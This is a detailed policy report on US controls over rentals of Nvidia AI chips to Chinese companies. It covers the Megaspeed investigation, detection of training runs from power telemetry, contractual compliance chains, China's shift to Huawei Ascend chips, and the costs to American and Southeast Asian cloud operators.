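Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, has raised most of these problems at once. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state-backed investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by the end of 2025.

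Megaspeed's ownership is disputed. Nvidia told the *New York Times* that Megaspeed was wholly owned and run by a company based outside China, with no Chinese shareholders, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of the newspaper's investigation. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. Both statements could be true, because a company can list no Chinese shareholders and still have Chinese backers further up its ownership chain.

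The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. That September a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, according to another summary of the *Times* reporting, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Officials worried that the company would ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected, without conclusive proof, that some chips had already gone to China.

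Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. Global News reports that Singapore's government has confirmed investigating "potential false declarations" about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere.

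Those steps are on the official record, but the claim that Megaspeed sent chips to China is still an allegation. So is a *Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia also says it visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*. The US government has promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". The Entity List decision in December did not require a conviction.

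Much of what people suspected Megaspeed of doing may have been legal. Before the November rule, a Singapore company could generally rent chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers, although importing the chips on a Chinese company's behalf could break the law. Investigators therefore have to establish who owned Megaspeed, where its chips went and who it bought them for. An ordinary customer form would mainly have helped establish ownership, which Nvidia and C4ADS still disagree about.

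### Telling training from other work

Most of the November rule applies both to training models and to running them, so BIS does not need to distinguish the two. The proposals to supervise dangerous training runs do depend on telling them apart, and a provider acting as a verifier would have to do so without reading the customer's code.

The chips in a large training run stop to exchange results after each step, so their power use rises and falls regularly, about once a second. Power use is less regular when chips answer users' requests, because the requests arrive at different times. Over longer periods, training runs close to full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training's synchronised peaks left about 3 per cent of the power capacity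 to spare, compared with 21 per cent for running models.

Network traffic provides further evidence, because chips in a training cluster communicate in recognisable patterns. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in 2023 and 2024 that companies often already collect such information to improve their services.

Three papers tested whether power and related readings can show what chips are being used for. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a sensor clamped around a chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

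| Test | Result when nobody disguises training | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with at most eight chips together |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy at separating training, running models and non-AI work | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training found, with 1% false alarms | Simulated data only |

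None of the three studies tested a real cluster of thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues' method identifies training by its regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it. Accuracy falls when a customer disguises training, to between 43 and 87 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases, although the disguise usually makes training slower or more expensive.

A small error rate can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider screens 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detects 98.9 per cent of training runs, so it would catch about 99 of them. It would also wrongly flag 3.06 per cent of the other 9,900 jobs, or about 303. About three-quarters of the flagged jobs would therefore not be training runs.

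Heim and colleagues also worried that a provider using an earlier classifier, which was 95 per cent accurate, might report an innocent customer to a regulator. They propose that the provider first screen customers by order size, which rules out nearly all ordinary ones. The provider would then ask the rest to declare what they are doing, compare their answers with the readings, and investigate unclear cases. A false alarm would then lead to a phone call, and the provider would have stronger evidence for any report it made.

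Rahman and Tajdari found that taking the readings did not measurably slow the chips, whereas a more detailed monitoring tool adds at least 1,200 per cent to a job's running time. But built-in readings are trustworthy only if the data centre's operator is honest. Although a customer renting machines normally can't change what the operator records, an operator that wants to keep a profitable tenant could send a regulator false data. External sensors avoid that problem, but they require giving an auditor physical access and probably monitoring the site continuously.

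### Confirming that a job is a recommender system

None of these methods can confirm that a customer qualifies for the November rule's exemption for recommender systems, since recommender systems need training too. If ByteDance trains a model on 5,000 rented H100s, a power meter may show that training is taking place, but not whether the finished model will recommend videos or write text.

The clearest evidence of what a customer is doing would be its code, data and finished model, which providers ordinarily do not see. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing, which isolates a job inside protected hardware, might eventually let a customer prove what it is running without showing the provider its code. The technique would first need more development.

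For now, a provider can ask for a signed declaration and put the exempt work on separate machines. It can also check whether the order fits the customer's business. A small online shop, for example, has little reason to rent 20,000 H100s for product recommendations. This check works badly for the largest customers, because a company with a billion users could plausibly need almost any number. The provider can't reliably tell a recommender from a chatbot by its traffic either, since both receive requests from users all day.

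An engineer could inspect the software with the customer's permission, but the customer could load different software afterward. Repeated, unannounced inspections would be more convincing and much more expensive. The report that suppliers must file with BIS at least gives investigators a written claim to check later, perhaps with help from former employees.

### How duties pass down through contracts

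Nvidia may sell chips to a server manufacturer, which sells servers to a data-centre operator, which rents machines to a reseller. Each company usually knows only the next one in the chain. BIS can penalise suppliers and cut off their access to American goods, so suppliers write conditions into their contracts, and their buyers impose similar conditions on the next customer.

Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule tests what a supplier knows at the time of each transaction. A careful supplier will therefore want a written promise from the buyer about customers the buyer may sign later. If the buyer breaks that promise, the supplier can refuse further sales or sue, but the chips it has already delivered will keep working.

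Nvidia had set its own condition before the rule came out. UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing* cites a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with private discussions, that the company would not currently sell chips to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. The *Financial Times* had reported a similar instruction, which Nvidia's sales teams delivered verbally. It applies worldwide but only to new contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*.

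CNBC describes Nvidia's limit as a share of chips, while TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* describes it as a share of revenue. An operator could pass one test and fail the other. If Chinese customers rent 60 per cent of its chips but mostly the older, cheaper ones, they may provide only 45 per cent of its revenue. The condition is unwritten, so the operator has to guess which figure matters.

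Nvidia's condition is also a poor substitute for the legal threshold set by BIS. An operator with 50,000 H100s at one site could rent 24,000 of them to Chinese companies and still meet the condition, although that is about 32 times the threshold. An operator with 500 H100s would fail the condition if it rented 300 to Chinese companies, even though 300 is well below the threshold.

Nvidia has made other changes that may do more to identify customers. It has cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half, and Southeast Asian providers must accept its Fleet Intelligence tracking to become official cloud partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A company in Singapore told the *Financial Times* that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

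A chipmaker can impose such conditions without waiting for Congress or BIS, because operators need its next generation of chips. But it loses revenue whenever it refuses a buyer, and it can change an unwritten condition at any time. Nvidia still listed Megaspeed as a cloud partner in November 2026, 17 months after putting it on the "no sell" list.

### Clouds compared with banks

In 2023 the technology newsletter Interconnected argued that customer checks might be easier for cloud providers than for banks. The United States had more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of cloud companies that mattered for AI. The largest already served banks and knew how to meet strict compliance rules. The argument still holds for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it is weaker for Southeast Asian operators that have grown quickly by serving a few Chinese tenants.

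Banks also get better evidence from their customers' ordinary business than cloud providers do. Two banks that handle the same payment can compare their records, but a cloud provider has no second company's records to check a training job against.

Nobody knows how often banks' customer checks fail, because regulators can count the reports that banks file and the customers they turn away, but not the money launderers who pass. Cloud regulators would have the same problem. If providers refused more customers, it could mean that the checks were working or that providers had become too cautious.

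Penalties for serving prohibited customers can lead companies to turn away legitimate ones. Banks under pressure from regulators sometimes drop whole groups of risky customers, a practice known as de-risking. An operator that could lose its supply of Nvidia chips has a similar reason to refuse a Singapore start-up with a Chinese-born founder, even if the start-up has no Chinese parent company. Refusal saves the operator the cost of an investigation, but the start-up loses its computing power, usually without any way to appeal.

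Compliance costs also favour large providers. Amazon can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of customers, while a new neocloud may have only a dozen. Interconnected warned that customer checks would strengthen the biggest cloud companies for this reason, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted such checks.

### Privacy and trade secrets

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify their customers' identities, and cloud companies objected that the rule was too vague to follow. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group, told the department that the rule's definition of infrastructure services lacked "a coherent and rational scope". The proposal asked each provider to run a "risk-based" programme to identify customers, but the coalition said it did not set adequate standards for these programmes. Without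 such standards, a provider could have spent heavily on checks and still not known whether it had complied.

The department had not settled the technical questions either. It asked the public which warning signs should lead a provider to presume that a foreign customer was training the kind of large model it was worried about, according to JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. The studies of power readings, published two years later, might now supply some of those signs.

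Customers may not want an American company or its government to hold the records that identity checks create, which can include passports, bank details and the names of private investors. Heim and colleagues warn that privacy law differs between countries, so an operator in Europe may not be free to send a US supplier everything BIS expects the supplier to collect. They recommend common international standards for identity checks.

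Monitoring the work itself could also expose trade secrets. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they do not include code, training data or model weights. This is fair for slow readings such as temperature and average power, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the design of AI models, and even their weights. An auditor with a very precise sensor might therefore learn a developer's trade secrets.

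Regulators may be able to limit this danger by collecting less data. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded power ten million times a second, but their detector worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter that needed only two readings a second. A rule could set a maximum level of detail as well as a minimum. It could also require a provider that competes with its customers to send the readings to an independent auditor.

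### What BIS can check for itself

BIS depends on suppliers and operators partly because its own inspections are slow. It put Megaspeed on the Entity List more than two years after opening an investigation. The Commerce and Justice departments say that under the Trump administration prosecutors have charged 17 people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations. That is evidence that investigators can build cases, but it is of little use for estimating how many they miss.

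Public records show only a small part of the trade in restricted Nvidia chips. C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Their value equals 0.3 per cent of Megaspeed's imports, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. The group recommends closer cooperation between BIS and governments in the region, and proper checks on buyers after a sale.

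BIS needs that cooperation because American agents have no police powers in Johor. Singaporean officers accompanied them to Megaspeed in June 2025. Malaysia has said it will not let anyone use its territory to get around export controls, but its own investigation concerns whether chips left the country and whether Malaysian law allowed them to leave.

Inspectors can look for smuggled chips by comparing serial numbers with sales records, but identifying who rents chips remotely takes more work. Even if all 1,000 H100s are in the right building, an inspector has to examine the operator's contracts, payments and login records to learn who is using them, and may then have to trace that customer's owners through several countries.

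## Whether restrictions speed up China's independent stack

If BIS succeeds in keeping Chinese companies off American chips abroad, most of them will turn to Huawei instead. Critics of the rule therefore expect it to help build an independent stack, meaning chips, cloud services, software and models that China can keep using if Washington objects. Restrictions seem to have pushed Chinese developers towards domestic chips and the software that runs on them. There is much less evidence that they have helped China make more chips, because Chinese factories already have more orders than they can fill.

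### What the claim requires

The critics argue that if American compute had stayed available, Chinese firms would have bought fewer domestic chips and Beijing would have invested less in producing them. Growth in Huawei's sales after a ban doesn't prove this, since demand for AI chips has risen almost everywhere since 2022.

More orders also bring an independent stack closer only if manufacturers can fill them, or if the extra income pays for better products later. The US ban on Nvidia chips makes Chinese firms want Huawei's, but the US also bars Chinese factories from the best chipmaking machines, which limits how many chips Huawei can sell. The ban on Nvidia chips could therefore help China's chipmakers while the two policies together still hold them back.

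### Nvidia's loss and Huawei's gain

Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who opposes new chip controls, points out in Townhall that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, a Reuters article by Baptista and Pan (2026), attributes the number to the research firm IDC. The table's 2025 figures for Nvidia and the whole market are worked back from IDC's percentage changes.

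| Chips shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 1.2 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | Just over 300,000 | 572,000 |
| All suppliers | About 1.9 million | 2.0 million |

Huawei gained about half as much as Nvidia lost. Other suppliers more than made up the rest, and nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Nvidia's share fell to 34 per cent, against 28 per cent for Huawei. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts Nvidia's share before the export controls at about 90 per cent. Nvidia's share for the whole of 2025 was 55 per cent, according to *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* (Dünya, 2026), a Turkish report that warns against comparing full-year and half-year figures directly.

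These figures show that Chinese buyers switched suppliers, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the switch to US policy alone. The US government reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, yet Nvidia shipped 44 per cent fewer chips than a year earlier. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was making Chinese companies seek approval before importing chips that the US allowed. IDC's counts don't separate the two governments' effects on shipments. They also count weak and powerful chips equally, and IDC did not specify whether it included smuggled chips.

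Some of Huawei's growth doesn't reflect Chinese manufacturing either. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that much of Huawei's current production depends on a stockpile of dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than 2 million of these dies to Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. Part of the rise in shipments therefore comes from Huawei using up foreign parts it can't easily replace.

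### Models trained and served on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have mostly used domestic chips to run finished models and kept their Nvidia chips for training. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first of them reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. The US government had sanctioned iFlytek, so the company had more reason than most to switch early, although it also used Nvidia chips through cloud services.

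In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to refine DeepSeek's largest model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. This was post-training, which adjusts a model after its main training run, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). The main run, called pre-training, takes far more computing. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded at running models but are struggling with training.

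DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, will be a harder test. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported on 3 November that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the newer Ascend 950 as the core hardware for the run. People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that training on Ascend chips had already begun, in a story that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The accounts may refer to different stages of the work.

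Running models on Chinese chips is further along. On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the state newspaper *Global Times*, reports DeepSeek's claim that Huawei's chips already handle large amounts of user traffic for its V4.1-Flash model. The performance figures are DeepSeek's own, but other developers can now download the code and test it, which makes the claim easier to check than most.

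### How the chips compare

The table compares two Nvidia chips with two of Huawei's. The memory and connection speeds come from Blablová and Rahman, except the Ascend 950DT's, which come from a Russian report, *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). Total processing performance (TPP) for the 910C is 16 times its 16-bit speed of 752 trillion operations a second. For the 950DT, it is 8 times the 8-bit speed of about 1,000 trillion operations a second given in a Korean OhmyNews article, *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*.

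| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Connection to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2024) | About 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.54 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (2026) | About 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |

Huawei's newer chip, the 950DT, has a lower TPP than its predecessor but has faster memory, much faster connections, and support for the 8-bit and 4-bit number formats that newer models use. On arithmetic alone, about two 950DTs match an H100, and four or five match a B200.

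The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026) relays a comparison from mainland Chinese media that is more favourable to Huawei. By that calculation, training a model with 2 trillion parameters would take 30,000 H100s, 60,000 Ascend 910Cs or 30,000 chips from the Ascend 950 series. Treating the 950 as equal to an H100 looks optimistic, because its specified arithmetic speed is half the H100's. Chips can also run slower than their specifications suggest. The 910C should reach 76 per cent of the H100's speed, but DeepSeek's tests found about 60 per cent.

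Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can fetch stored numbers, and it often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is answering users. The chip has to read billions of parameters to produce each small piece of text, and it sits idle until they arrive. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, has more than 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, over five times as much as the 950DT.

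Huang has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, because it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk replies that chips exchange data with each other much more slowly than they read their own memory. A group of eight B200s can read 64 TB/s from memory but exchange only 14.4 TB/s between chips. A cluster of weaker chips has to divide a model into more pieces, so the chips spend more time waiting for each other, and adding more eventually stops helping.

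This objection is weaker against the 950DT than it was against the 910C, because the 950DT's connections are slightly faster on paper than the B200's. Huawei built telecoms networks long before it built AI chips, and OhmyNews reports that the company can join up to 8,192 of the new chips in a single system. Nobody outside Huawei appears to have confirmed how well such a system trains a frontier model.

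Software is a separate problem. Nvidia has refined its CUDA tools for more than 15 years, while Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019. Developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them convert their code. But Huawei doesn't have to match all of CUDA to be useful to a large customer. If DeepSeek tells Huawei which calculations its models use most, engineers can tune only those.

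Restrictions probably speed up this software work more than any other part of the stack. Export controls don't limit how much Chinese programmers can work on CANN, and a developer that can't get Nvidia chips has a strong reason to pay for that work. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is already moving its code libraries from CUDA to CANN.

### What limits Chinese output

Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than customers want, according to Hindustan Times. If these are Ascend 950s with a TPP of 8,000, together they would have about as much computing power as 380,000 H100s.

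One cause of the shortage is a lack of advanced manufacturing equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all the machines that print the finest circuits, and Chinese factories can't buy its most advanced ones. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes most of Huawei's chips, has to use older equipment and gets fewer working chips from each batch. Blablová and Rahman put the share of chips that work below 50 per cent in 2025, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC for the same generation of chip.

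The other cause is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other to pass data to the processor quickly. Washington tightened its controls on HBM sales to China in December 2024. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, planned to begin limited production of an advanced version called HBM3E even though only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips work, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. The market leader, South Korea's SK Hynix, gets about 70 per cent. CXMT would therefore get about a third as much usable memory from the same number of attempts, and one source told Reuters that this memory performs more like the previous generation.

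Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume by late November. Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM but does not name the manufacturer.

When factories can't make more, extra demand mainly raises prices. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chipmakers have raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent, although Reuters attributes this partly to the cost of memory. Higher prices give chipmakers more money to invest, so a restriction in 2026 could still lead to more production in 2028 or 2029. But Chinese companies can't buy the machines that ASML isn't allowed to sell them, so they would first have to develop their own. The *Wall Street Journal* story puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips.

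### Beijing's policy before and after the controls

China's government wanted domestic AI chips well before the US restricted exports of Nvidia's. A 2017 national plan identified hardware as one of China's weaknesses and set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The government has since put large sums into domestic chipmaking.

But for five years after the plan, Chinese companies mostly ignored Huawei's chips. When the Ascend 910A came out in 2019, its 16-bit speed on paper was about twice that of Nvidia's V100. Developers stayed with Nvidia anyway, because the government's wishes gave them little reason to rewrite working software. The controls added a commercial reason to switch, since a company that depended entirely on Nvidia could now lose its supply. This is probably the best evidence that restrictions changed what Chinese firms bought.

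This evidence isn't conclusive. Huawei's CANN software was new in 2019, and the company soon lost access to TSMC's factories, so developers might have bought more Ascend chips in later years even without a ban on Nvidia chips. The ban is also less likely to have greatly increased Beijing's investment, since its plan and funding were already in place.

Beijing's import approvals suggest that loosening the controls now would not reverse the shift. Chinese companies want H200s and Washington has been willing to license some, but Chinese officials have still held them back. According to Hindustan Times, Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a US congressional commission on China, says China intends to steal the technology, build it, or both, because its leaders think they cannot depend on democratic countries. This evidence does not show how Beijing would have behaved if Washington had never restricted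 chips. Four years of controls may have convinced officials who once tolerated imports that American supply was unreliable. Critics could therefore be right that the controls hardened China's policy, even if lifting them would not soften it as they expect.

### What a statistical test would need

Economists would normally test the claim by comparing companies that lost access to American technology with similar companies that kept it. The chip controls of October 2022 are hard to study this way because they applied to all of China at once. The Entity List is more promising because Washington has added Chinese firms to it at different times. A researcher could track a firm's patents and purchases of Chinese parts before and after its listing, then compare them with an unlisted rival's.

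However, Washington often lists firms because they are advancing quickly in a field that worries it, and such firms might have patented more anyway. Comparing them with unlisted firms could therefore make the controls seem to stimulate innovation when they did not. The comparison could also hide a real effect. If unlisted firms switch to Chinese suppliers too because they fear being listed next, the two groups will look alike even though the list has changed both.

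Patents are a poor measure of an independent stack because a company can patent a chip design that no Chinese factory can make. A useful study would have to measure the number of working chips, the share of training that companies do on them, and the cost of the results.

### The satellite precedent

In Townhall, Tiahrt cites the 1998 law on satellite exports as a precedent for chip controls. Foreign manufacturers responded to that law with "ITAR-free" satellites, and he writes that the Defense and State Departments later concluded it was harming American industry and national security.

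He gives no figures for how much market share American companies lost, and he does not separate the law's effect from other causes. European manufacturers already knew how to build satellites and had government support, so they might have gained market share even without the law. A fair test would compare American companies' share of foreign orders, which the law affected, with their share of orders from American customers, which it did not. If both shares fell equally, the law was probably not the main reason.

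Two differences between chips and satellites weaken the comparison, even if the law did all the damage Tiahrt describes. European satellite makers could replace American parts with equally good ones from elsewhere, but Huawei can't yet do that with memory or chipmaking machines, because the United States and its allies restrict those too. The satellite law also made it harder to export to friendly countries, which gave a Canadian or French operator a reason to avoid American parts. The limit on rentals applies mainly to Chinese companies, although the licences for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries are more like the satellite law.

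Tiahrt's point about the form of the law applies better here. Officials could not correct the satellite rules themselves because Congress had written them into a statute. BIS can amend its November rule whenever it likes, but it could not amend restrictions that Congress wrote into the defence bill.

### Whether ending rentals adds to the push

By November 2026 Chinese companies had faced chip bans for four years, so the rental rule could only add to a shift that had already begun. In September, according to The Standard, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called training on domestic chips one of the company's biggest strategic bets. He told investors he expected Huawei's chips to catch up with Nvidia's within a few years. Alibaba announced its Zhenwu V900 chip in the same month, and Huawei set out plans for new chips through 2029.

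Those decisions came before the rule, but companies may already have expected one. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, and a careful developer might have prepared for losing its rented compute. The rule therefore probably did not start the shift, but the threat of it may have contributed.

Rentals had also relieved some of the pressure from the chip bans. A Chinese laboratory that couldn't buy Blackwell chips could rent them in Malaysia to train its flagship model and use Huawei's Ascend chips to answer users' questions. Ending these rentals affects training, where Chinese developers had switched least to domestic chips. Leading developers have said they will adopt chips from Huawei and Alibaba faster because of the rule, according to a report by the brokerage Orient Securities described in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.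 Such statements are easy to make and please Beijing, so actual orders will be better evidence.

Shares in some of Huawei's suppliers rose by the daily limit of 10 or 20 per cent in the days before 1 December. Investors evidently expected chipmakers to benefit, but they were also reacting to reports that Huawei might greatly increase production. The economist Haishi Li told Pak that the controls are good for Chinese chipmakers and will slow innovation at Chinese AI firms. Both can happen because the chipmakers' customers are paying more for less computing power.

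Chinese companies were renting roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, and replacing that lost capacity with Huawei's chips would take a long time. An Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H100, so Huawei would need to make about 2 million of them. That is more than two and a half years of production at its planned 2026 rate. Even at the 100,000 chips a month that some investors expect, it would take 20 months and leave no chips for Huawei's existing customers.

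The November rule also reduces the supply of Chinese-designed chips in the short term. According to a *Financial Times* report cited by ChinaTalk, TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu because BIS tightened the checks that foreign factories must make. ByteDance and Baidu may move some of their designs to SMIC, where they would compete with Huawei's for the same scarce equipment. This could help SMIC's finances without increasing China's total chip supply for a year or two.

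### If the critics are right

Even if restrictions make China's chip industry grow faster, they could still benefit the United States if Chinese companies lose more computing power than they gain from new factories. Rhodium Group modelled two policies under both slow and fast growth in Chinese chip production. One lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, and the other is the wider crackdown on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales. The table gives American computing power in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use.

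| US policy | Slow growth in Chinese chips | Fast growth in Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Firm controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If US policy makes no difference to Chinese production, controls give the United States a larger lead in both columns. The critics' best case is that controls alone turn slow growth in Chinese production into fast growth. Even then, the United States would have 5 times China's computing power in 2030 with either open rentals or controls. In 2027, it would have 12 times China's computing power with controls, compared with 7 times with open rentals.

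On these numbers, controls backfire by 2030 only if they speed up Chinese production by more than the whole gap between Rhodium Group's slow and fast cases. But the numbers are assumptions about growth, not measurements of how China responds, and they stop at 2030. If China had fast-growing chip factories in that year, it would be in a much stronger position by 2035 than if it were still renting compute. Washington could also cut off rented compute in 2030, but it could do little about chips China made itself. The critics' argument is therefore more persuasive for the 2030s than for the next few years, when supporters of controls think the contest over AI may be decided.

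### What 2027 could show

DeepSeek V5 should be the clearest single test of Chinese training hardware. If DeepSeek trains it mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips and it comes close to the best American models, it will show for the first time that Chinese chips can train a model of that quality. Training time will matter as much as performance. A good model that took twice as long to train would show that Chinese chips are usable, but also that losing Nvidia's chips had slowed DeepSeek down. Even a complete success would be weak evidence that the rule caused it, because DeepSeek chose Huawei before the rule came out.

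Production figures would be better evidence of cause. In September, before BIS acted, Huawei announced its plans for 2027, so they can serve as a baseline. If Huawei only meets them, the rule has probably not sped up production yet. If Huawei and SMIC build new capacity well beyond the plans, and CXMT's yields rise enough to supply the memory, the critics' case becomes much stronger. Better yields alone would be weaker evidence, since CXMT started developing HBM3E as early as 2024.

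BIS will decide rental applications case by case, so some Chinese companies could keep renting chips abroad while others lose access. If those that lose access order far more Ascends than similar companies that keep it, rentals were holding back demand for Chinese chips. If both groups buy every Ascend they can get, the rule has changed little, and the limit is still how many chips China's factories can make.

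## What restrictions cost American firms and their customers

Nvidia and other opponents of restriction warn that turning away Chinese customers will cost American companies money and hand business to foreign competitors. The losses depend on what a company sells, because chip designers, hyperscalers and neoclouds earn very different amounts from Chinese customers. So far, the November rule seems to have hurt Southeast Asian operators more than any American group, and American cloud providers may even gain customers in the region.

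### Who earns money from Chinese customers

Nvidia made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October, the journalist Maggie Eastland reports. It has since stopped selling the H200 there and told investors not to expect any revenue from the country. By comparison, SpaceX charges Anthropic $3.75 billion a quarter under one rental deal.

The limit on rentals doesn't apply to those direct sales, but it affects Nvidia through operators outside China, which bought chips partly because Chinese companies wanted to rent them. If operators paid an illustrative $15,000 for each of the roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October at Johor and Batam sites with probable Chinese tenants, they spent about $10.5 billion. Direct sales at the October quarter's pace would have come to $8 billion over the same ten months, so Chinese renters may have been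 worth more to Nvidia than Chinese buyers.

The rent goes to the operators, who would earn $17.5 billion a year from a million H100-equivalents at $2 per chip per hour. Large customers probably pay less. If Tencent's $1.2 billion contract for 15,000 B200s runs for five years, the price is about 80 cents an hour per H100-equivalent. At that rate, operators would earn about $7 billion a year from a million H100-equivalents.

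American hyperscalers receive an unknown share of this money. Oracle has the largest known exposure. It runs a cluster in Johor for ByteDance, and in November it reportedly cancelled a 100,000-chip lease to Tencent. At $2 per chip per hour, that lease would have brought in about $1.75 billion a year. CoreWeave rents to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so its income probably depends far more on those companies than on China.

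Some Southeast Asian companies, such as the Johor operator DayOne, probably depend on Chinese customers for most of their income. Their losses could be severe even if the rule barely affected the American cloud industry as a whole.

### Whether other customers will take the chips

If Chinese companies rent about 1 million of the roughly 9 million H100-equivalents that King estimates are available worldwide, everyone else rents at most 8 million. Moving the Chinese companies' entire share to other customers would give them about an eighth more.

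The largest American developers could probably use that much. Google owns more AI compute than any other company and is still renting 110,000 chips from SpaceX. The US government also treats advanced chips as scarce. Under its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, an exporter must show that a sale will not divert factory capacity from American customers, and shipments of each product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of that product's shipments to American customers.

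But the shortage varies by region, and Southeast Asia already has more capacity than it can rent out. A frontier developer might also hesitate to put its model weights in a building whose previous tenants it can't identify.

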